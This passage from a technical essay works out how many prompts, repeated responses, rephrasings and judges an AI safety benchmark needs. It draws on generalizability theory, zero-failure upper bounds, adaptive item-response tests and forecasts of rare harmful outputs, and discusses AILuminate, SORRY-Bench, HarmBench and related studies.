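Repeating prompts shrinks only the second term, while adding new prompts shrinks both. If the prompts already exist and the number of responses is fixed, it is always best to use as many prompts as possible, with one response to each.

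Prompts cost money to write and check, however. Let a prompt cost *c* and a response, including its judging, cost *d*. A budget B buys n = B/(c + rd) prompts, so the variance becomes

(P + E/r)(c + rd)/B

When we multiply out the brackets, only two of the four terms depend on r. One is Pdr, which grows with r, and the other is Ec/r, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, and so

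r = √(c/d × E/P)

The worked example above gave variances of 0.149 for noise and 0.0481 for prompts. The prompt figure includes both the general prompt variance and the interaction between model and prompt, since both change a single model's score when the prompts change. If a prompt costs as much as a response, the formula gives 1.8, or about 2 repeats per prompt. If a prompt costs 50 times as much, it gives about 12 repeats.

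The table shows what two budgets would buy if a response costs one cent. Each cell gives the number of prompts and the standard error of the category score in percentage points.

| Responses per prompt | Prompt costs 1 cent, budget $20 | Prompt costs 50 cents, budget $510 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 prompts, 1.40 | 1,000 prompts, 1.40 |
| 2 | 667 prompts, 1.36 | 981 prompts, 1.12 |
| 5 | 333 prompts, 1.53 | 927 prompts, 0.92 |
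| 12 | 154 prompts, 1.98 | 823 prompts, 0.86 |
| 50 | 39 prompts, 3.61 | 510 prompts, 1.00 |

The exact number of responses per prompt matters little near the best value. When prompts are expensive, five responses per prompt are nearly as good as twelve. When prompts are cheap, a second response adds almost nothing, and collecting 50 is much worse than collecting one.

### When the answer changes

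Larsen's figures for Llama 3.1 8B suggest less noise between responses to the same prompt than the worked example, which has a 30% unsafe rate. At temperature 1.0, an average of 7.4% of the five responses to each prompt differed from that prompt's most common label, so the noise variance is no more than about 0.07. The model failed to refuse about 21% of the time overall. If that rate also holds at temperature 1.0, the total variance is about 0.16, of which at least 0.09 is between prompts. The formula then gives one response per prompt if a new prompt costs the same as a response, and at most about six if it costs 50 times as much. However, these prompts cover many subjects. Prompts within one hazard category would probably differ less, which favours more repeats. Copyright prompts, where the model's responses vary most, may justify more repeats than self-harm prompts in the same benchmark.

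A tester can find out whether repeating prompts helps by running a small pilot with several responses to each of a few dozen prompts. *The Dice Roll Method* first recommended fixed numbers of runs for its questions about brands, but later withdrew them. In its corrected analysis, five runs gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.96 for 250 distinct questions but only 0.27 for five versions of one question. The paper now calculates the number of runs from the ratio of noise to the differences between prompts in a pilot.

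The cost ratio also depends on how many models share the prompts. If a tester sends the same prompts to ten models, each repeat requires ten responses, but the tester writes each prompt only once. If writing a prompt costs as much as 50 responses, it is then worth running about 4 repeats per model instead of 12.

Repeating prompts helps more when comparing models on the same prompts than when scoring one model, because the prompts' general difficulty cancels out and only the interaction and the noise remain. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models on tests of ability and found that the noise was usually larger than the interaction. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, comparing two models problem by problem and averaging repeated attempts cut the smallest detectable difference from about 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.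 If two models share each prompt and the worked example's interaction of 0.0059 replaces 0.0481, the formula gives about 4 repeats when a prompt costs the same as a response, and 25 when it costs as much as 50 responses. Wang's data contain no safety tests, and models may differ more in which requests they refuse than in which problems they solve, which would increase the interaction and reduce both numbers of repeats.

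When a second response is worthwhile, it can come from a reworded prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that much of the variation in a model's labels came from how the same request was worded. Rewording the prompt averages out this variation as well as the noise between responses, while repeating it exactly averages out only the noise. If rewording is easy, as it is when a language model drafts the variants and a person checks that the request hasn't changed, a tester who can collect five responses per request should usually use five phrasings.

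## How many prompts does a category score need?

Repeats and rewordings average out only part of the error in a category score. The rest depends on how many different seed requests the tester uses, and the tester can use a D study to work out how many are enough.

### The D-study formulas

Suppose a tester plans a test of one hazard category with n seed requests, V phrasings of each request, r responses to each prompt and J judges, each of whom labels every response. Every model receives the same prompts. To predict the error in a model's unsafe rate, the tester divides each variance component by the number of separate draws of it that enter the average. A test with 100 requests in five phrasings has 100 draws of the request component and 500 of the phrasing component. The relative error variance is

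σ²(pi)/n + σ²(pv:i)/nV + σ²(e)/nVr + σ²(pj)/J + σ²(pij)/nJ

Here σ²(pi) and σ²(pv:i) come from a model's particular weaknesses on a request and on one phrasing of it, and σ²(e) is sampling noise. A judge may also be harsher on one model than on another, either in general, σ²(pj), or on a single request, σ²(pij). The absolute error variance includes all of this plus the components that move every model's rate together:

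σ²(i)/n + σ²(v:i)/nV + σ²(j)/J + σ²(ij)/nJ

These are the general difficulty of the requests and phrasings, the judges' general strictness, and their strictness on particular requests. Both formulas leave out the judges' own inconsistency and some higher-order interactions, most of which shrink quickly as the test grows. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a shorter version of the relative formula that includes only items and raters.

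Adding prompts does not reduce the two judge terms σ²(pj)/J and σ²(j)/J, because neither is divided by n, the number of prompts. It also does not reduce the variance from the general effects of templates if the tester puts every request into the same few templates.

Ignoring these terms makes confidence intervals less reliable as a test gets larger. In simulations by Messing, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. If judges' rates for a model again average 6%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, a tester who uses one judge and counts only the variation between responses will publish an interval that contains that average about 83% of the time with 141 prompts, 51% with 1,000, and 17% with 12,000.

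### One set of components, several answers

The small G study of three models and four prompts gave variance components of 0.0367 for models, 0.0422 for prompts, 0.0059 for their interaction and 0.149 for sampling noise. With one response to each of n prompts, the relative error variance is 0.155/n and the absolute error variance is 0.197/n. A generalizability coefficient of 0.9 requires a relative error variance of at most a ninth of the model component, or 0.0041, which takes 39 prompts. A dependability index of 0.9 sets the same limit on the absolute error variance and takes 49 prompts. An absolute standard error of 2 percentage points, which is a variance of 0.0004, takes 494 prompts.

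| Purpose | Target | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rank models as different as the three in the example | Generalizability coefficient of 0.9 | 39 |
| Place such models on an absolute scale | Dependability index of 0.9 | 49 |
| State the unsafe rate of a single model with a 10% rate | Standard error of 2 points | 225 |
| State the unsafe rate of a typical model in the example | Standard error of 2 points | 494 |
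| Tell apart two models whose rates differ by 5 points | 80% chance of a significant difference | 974 |

Ranking takes few prompts here because the models differ so much, with a standard deviation of 19 points. If a buyer were choosing among models that average 5% with a standard deviation of 2 points, reaching a coefficient of 0.9 would take up to about 1,060 prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab explains the same problem by how much information each prompt gives about a model, which is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a safe response. A prompt that a model handles safely 99% of the time gives a twenty-fifth as much information as one it handles safely half the time. A benchmark can therefore have high overall reliability and still be unable to rank the safest models, because they pass nearly everything.

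The figure of 225 prompts comes from the variance of a single response, which is q(1 − q) for a model with unsafe rate q, however much of it comes from the prompts and however much from sampling noise. At a 10% rate the variance is 0.09, and dividing it by 0.0004, the square of the 0.02 target for the standard error, gives 225. That target suits a 10% rate, where it is a fifth of the rate, but for a model at 2% it is as large as the rate itself. Keeping the standard error at a fifth of the rate takes 1,225 prompts at 2% and 4,975 at 0.5%.

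All these figures hold only if the judge is equally harsh on every model. If the judge's harshness varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 5 points, the tester needs 99 prompts instead of 39. If it varies by 7 points, no number of prompts will bring the coefficient to 0.9, and the tester has to add judges.

The variance components also differ between hazard categories. In Messing's AILuminate data, the variance from judges' inconsistency on repeated verdicts was 0.001 for specialised advice and 0.033 for sex-related crimes. A tester should therefore run a small pilot in each category before deciding how many prompts it needs.

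### What 1,000 prompts settle in AILuminate

With 1,000 independent prompts in a category, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points for a system with a 5% unsafe rate and about 0.4 for one with a 2% rate. That is precise enough for most statements about a rate, but less so for a grade, which depends on the ratio of two rates, each with its own error.

Suppose a system gives unsafe responses to 3% of the prompts in a category and the reference model to 2%. The ratio of 1.5 is on the border between Good and Fair. If the errors of the two rates are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.9 to 2.6, which covers much of Good and most of Fair. Over all 12,000 prompts, the same two rates would give an interval from 1.3 to 1.8. Both models receive the same prompts, so the errors are not fully independent and both intervals are somewhat narrower. But the category grades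 are still much less certain than the overall grade, though MLCommons reports both on the same five-step scale.

Ghosh and colleagues use the higher of two accessible models' rates as the reference, both in each category and overall. This makes the reference slightly too high on average, and the grades slightly too generous, because chance raises one measured rate more than the other. If both models have a true rate of 2%, the higher measured rate will average about 2.25% over 1,000 prompts. Over 12,000 prompts the bias shrinks to less than a tenth of a percentage point.

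### Reworded prompts count for less

Two phrasings of one request tend to get the same verdict, so the second adds less information than a new request would. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the variance in verdicts that comes from differences between requests. Dividing the number of prompts by the *design effect* from survey statistics, 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where V is the number of phrasings per request, gives the equivalent number of independent prompts.

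A test with 100 requests in ten phrasings each, and a correlation of 0.5 between phrasings of the same request, has a design effect of 5.5, so its 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 182 independent ones. Half as many prompts, with five phrasings per request, would be equivalent to about 167. Adding more phrasings can never raise this number above 100/0.5, or 200, because the terms σ²(i)/n and σ²(pi)/n in the D-study formulas do not depend on V, the number of phrasings per request.

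The data of Zhou and colleagues imply correlations from 0.14 to 0.75, which would make 100 requests in ten phrasings equivalent to about 130 to 440 independent prompts. Rewording therefore still helps when new requests are hard to write. Messing found a similar pattern when comparing ways to divide a fixed number of model calls on the knowledge test MMLU. Once every available question had been used, further calls with the same instructions did not reduce the error, but spreading them over several wordings of the instructions cut it roughly in half.

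The same reduction applies to AILuminate's prompts that share a seed. If a category's 1,000 prompts were 500 pairs with a correlation of 0.5 within each pair, they would provide as much information as 667 independent prompts. MLCommons could calculate the actual figure, since it required suppliers to hand over the templates they used to generate prompts from seeds.

Prompts from the same supplier form much larger clusters, so even a weak similarity among them matters. Suppose unsafe rates average 5% and vary between suppliers with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With three suppliers, 1,000 prompts then give only as much precision as about 590 independent prompts for a claim that extends to other suppliers' prompts.

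SORRY-Bench has only ten requests per category. Xie and colleagues wanted equal coverage of many narrow topics because they found that older test sets contained more than three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. If a model complies with three of the ten, the 95% interval for its compliance rate in that category runs from 7% to 65%. Rewording each request in 20 ways brings the total to 210 prompts per category. But if responses to versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, those 210 prompts give only as much information as 19 independent ones. AIR-BENCH 2024 has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories, or about 18 per category.

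Ten requests can still be enough to detect a very large difference between models. Xie and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Flash was the only model to refuse requests for legal advice consistently, while most others complied. A model that refuses all ten requests and one that complies with nine almost certainly differ. But ten requests are too few to tell whether a model's compliance rate is 20% or 40%. Testing more than 50 models, as Xie and colleagues did, doesn't make each model's rate more precise, since they all received the same ten requests.

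### How many prompts other measurements need

The number of prompts needed also depends on what the tester measures. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's safety without reading its responses. They give the model a harmful request and measure how closely its internal activity points in a "refusal direction", the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in a well-behaved reference model. Their test uses 11 harmless prompts, 11 harmful prompts, and 11 harmful prompts each placed inside a jailbreak story.

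To see whether 11 prompts were enough, they wrote 200 prompts of each kind, drew between 1 and 100 of them at random, and repeated each draw 1,000 times on Llama 3.1 8B. For direct harmful requests, the standard deviation of the average alignment fell from 0.062 with one prompt to 0.018 with 11. For jailbreak prompts, it fell from 0.147 to 0.042. Both 11-prompt values are close to the expected value, which is the one-prompt value divided by the square root of 11.

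The result does not apply to unsafe rates, because the alignment score is continuous and varies much less from one prompt to the next than a safe-or-unsafe label does. For a model with a 30% unsafe rate, a single label has a standard deviation of 0.46, so 11 prompts leave a standard error of 14 percentage points. The difference between the two kinds of harmful prompt probably also holds for unsafe rates. Jailbreak prompts varied so much more that a test would need five to six times as many of them to reach the same precision, which suggests that AILuminate's knowledgeable persona may need more prompts than its naive one.

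Resampling of this kind can also make a test look more stable than it is. When a tester repeatedly draws 100 prompts from a pool of 200, the draws overlap heavily, and their averages agree partly for that reason. If every draw includes all 200, the averages are identical, although another 200 prompts might have given a different average.

### Splitting the sample by persona and language

AILuminate has 1,000 prompts per category, but the rate for one persona uses only 500 of them. If a tester divided those 500 evenly among four languages, each language would have 125. For a 5% unsafe rate, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 prompts, 1.0 with 500, and 1.9 with 125.

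Comparisons between cells need even more data. With 500 prompts per persona, the gap between the personas has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the tester splits the same 1,000 prompts between two languages to test whether the persona gap differs between them, the standard error of that difference is 2.8 points. Detecting this interaction therefore takes four times as many prompts as detecting a persona gap of the same size.

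Small cells also produce false alarms. Twelve hazards, two personas and four languages make 96 cells. If each cell has 50 prompts and the true unsafe rate is 5% everywhere, three or four cells will show 12% or more by chance, and a tester who looks only at the worst cells will mostly see these chance results.

Partial pooling, the method behind HiBayES, is one remedy. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it particularly for cells with fewer than 20 data points, where conventional tests are unreliable. In its simplest form, the estimate for a cell keeps this share of the cell's distance from the average:

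τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here τ² is the variance between the cells' true rates and s² is the sampling variance of one cell's rate. If true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points around a mean of 5%, a cell with 50 prompts keeps about 49% of its distance from that mean. An observed rate of 12% therefore moves to about 8%.

The formula also shows how much pooling can hide. If a model responds unsafely to 20% of requests from knowledgeable users in Hindi about weapons, and the 50 prompts in that cell show exactly that rate, the pooled estimate is 12%. With 500 prompts in the cell, it would be 19%. A tester can refine the method by pooling towards the averages for the hazard, the persona and the language, which preserves a weakness that affects all Hindi prompts but still understates one that appears only in a single combination.

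Pooling is better used to decide which cells to retest. The tester can publish the raw and pooled rates side by side, then run 200 new prompts in each of the few cells with the highest raw rates. With 200 prompts, a true rate of 20% is easy to tell from 5%. Retesting five cells takes 1,000 prompts, whereas adding 200 to every cell would take 19,200. The retest has to use new prompts because the old ones helped to select the cells, so their rates are likely to be too high.

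### When no response is unsafe

A model's true rate of unsafe responses can be above zero even if a test finds none. If that rate is p and the responses are independent, the chance that all n are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/n.

| Responses, all safe | 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
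| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% |

If a system gives no unsafe responses to a category's 1,000 prompts, the result is still consistent with a true unsafe rate of 0.3%, three times the limit for AILuminate's Excellent grade. Showing that a system meets the 0.1% limit would take about 3,000 responses in the category, all of them safe. The grade allows one unsafe response in 1,000, which raises the upper bound on the true rate to 0.47%. A system with a true rate of 0.3% has a 20% chance of an Excellent grade in a category, and a system with a true rate of exactly 0.1% has a 26% chance of missing it. The overall grade is more precise, because 12 unsafe responses in 12,000 put the upper bound at 0.16%.

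A judge's false alarms make such low rates hard to demonstrate. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of safe responses, a perfectly safe system has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 prompts without a flag. People could correct false alarms by rechecking the flagged responses, but they would still miss the unsafe responses that the judge had passed. If the judge catches only 70% of unsafe responses, the bound from 1,000 prompts rises from 0.30% to 0.43%.

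Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this arithmetic to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and asks how much a perfect result should change someone's mind. The answer depends on which two rates of unsafe responses are being compared. By Kaur's formula, 1,000 safe responses cut the odds that a system's rate is 0.2% rather than 0.1% by a factor of 2.7, and cutting them tenfold takes about 2,300. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 safe responses are enough for a tenfold cut.

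For very rare failures, the number of prompts needed becomes impractical. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible benchmark and calculates that even a perfect result would not halve the odds that a model fails at twice the acceptable rate, if that doubled rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that evaluators should rely on other kinds of evidence for such categories. One candidate is a skilled attack on the particular model. If an attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match this when the unsafe rate is 0.1%. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and an evaluator would have to measure them for a real attack. An attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models gives no information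 when it fails.

### Tests of about ten prompts

Some researchers report that a few prompts, chosen with item response theory to separate models well, can replace a whole benchmark. The information from a prompt is a²P(1 − P), where a is its discrimination and P is the probability that the model responds safely. An *adaptive test* sends one prompt, updates its estimate of the model's safety, and picks the unused prompt that would give the most information at that estimate.

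In the study of eight benchmarks by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, about ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. The resulting model rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. With 50 prompts, however, random selection did at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

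Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, measured how many prompts an adaptive test needs before its ranking of ten new models has a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking on the full benchmark:

| Benchmark | Full size | Adaptive prompts needed | Correlation with the same number of random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-BENCH 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
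| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |

On HarmBench, random selection did as well as adaptive selection. On SafetyBench, about 556 random prompts were enough, and adaptive selection never matched random selection. Spagliardi and colleagues found that adaptive selection usually helps most where a few prompts separate models much better than the rest, although HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests did not fit this pattern well.

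These results fit the D study, which needed only 39 random prompts to rank widely different models. The short tests also rank models that range from very permissive to very strict, but they do not estimate a low unsafe rate precisely. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a fixed test of 25 prompts recovered the score for refusal strictness with a typical error of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly 50 times the unsafe rate allowed for AILuminate's top grade. The share of unsafe responses in an adaptive test is also not an unsafe rate, because the method deliberately picks prompts that the model might answer either safely or unsafely.

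Short tests are also poor at finding rare failures. Both groups discarded prompts on which the models did not differ, and Spagliardi and colleagues also discarded prompts on which the models differed only slightly. But the next model could fail a prompt that every model so far has handled safely. The method also summarises each model in a single number, which can misrepresent a model with an uneven profile, such as Gemma 4 31B.

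A short test requires a large calibration first. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed responses from well over 100 models to learn which prompts are informative, and even then chance affected which prompts they chose. When they split the models into two halves, the 25 AdvBench prompts that seemed most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. A statistical correction raised this to 68%. Short tests are therefore best for repeated checks, such as on each new version of a model during training, while the full benchmark is better for the published score.

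### Average and worst case

All the D-study calculations concern an average, but people who worry about severe harm often care more about the worst prompt. Suppose two models both have an unsafe rate of 2%. The first fails on the same 20 of 1,000 prompts every time, so anyone who finds one of the 20 gets harmful help. The second fails 2% of the time on every prompt, so a user who sends any one prompt 50 times has a 64% chance of getting harmful help at least once.

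Real results usually look more like the first model. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sent each prompt three times to each of four models, and 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model produced no failure. A few combinations accounted for most of the failures, and some failed all three times. Category scores stayed high because so many other prompts got safe responses.

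A single unsafe response also means different things for estimating how often a model fails and for establishing whether it can do harm. In a test of 520 prompts, one unsafe response is evidence that the rate is closer to 0.5% than to 1%, because a 1% rate would produce about five. Kaur calculates that this result is nearly seven times as likely at the lower rate. But if an evaluator can reproduce the response, it proves that the model can do harm, however many safe responses it also gives. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends calling benchmark results an "observed rate" or "failure frequency" and keeping the word "probability" for estimates calibrated against real use.

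The worst result in a test also tends to get worse as the test grows, so a tester cannot compare the worst cases of two benchmarks of different sizes. The same applies to categories. If all twelve AILuminate categories had a true rate of 5%, the highest of the twelve measured rates would average about 6.1%, and the model's "weakest category" would be the weakest only by chance.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this growth to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. The method starts from each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one response to it shows the harmful behaviour. A probability far below 1% can still matter when users send millions of queries. The paper then examines how the highest elicitation probabilities rise with the number of queries.

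Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous 1% each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the most dangerous 0.1% at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −6 and −4, so the exponent shrank by a third when the group became ten times smaller. The method assumes that the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each further tenfold reduction. The next two exponents are then −2.67 and −1.78, which predicts that the most dangerous of 100,000 queries will produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. In practice, the researchers transform the ten highest values so that this pattern becomes a straight line, then fit a line to them.

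The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models, all from 2024. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the highest probability among up to 90,000 queries, made from samples of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve. The average error was still a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% accuracy figure, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

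The forecasts show that a test of 1,000 queries contains information about failures that did not occur in it, but collecting that information takes more than 1,000 safe-or-unsafe labels. Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by repetition would take tens of thousands of responses to one query. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of a particular harmful text from the model's word probabilities, which outside testers often cannot see. The forecast also applies only to further queries from the same source as the test. The queries in these experiments came from a program that did not adapt to the model's answers, so a persistent human attacker could find a worse query sooner than the forecast predicts.
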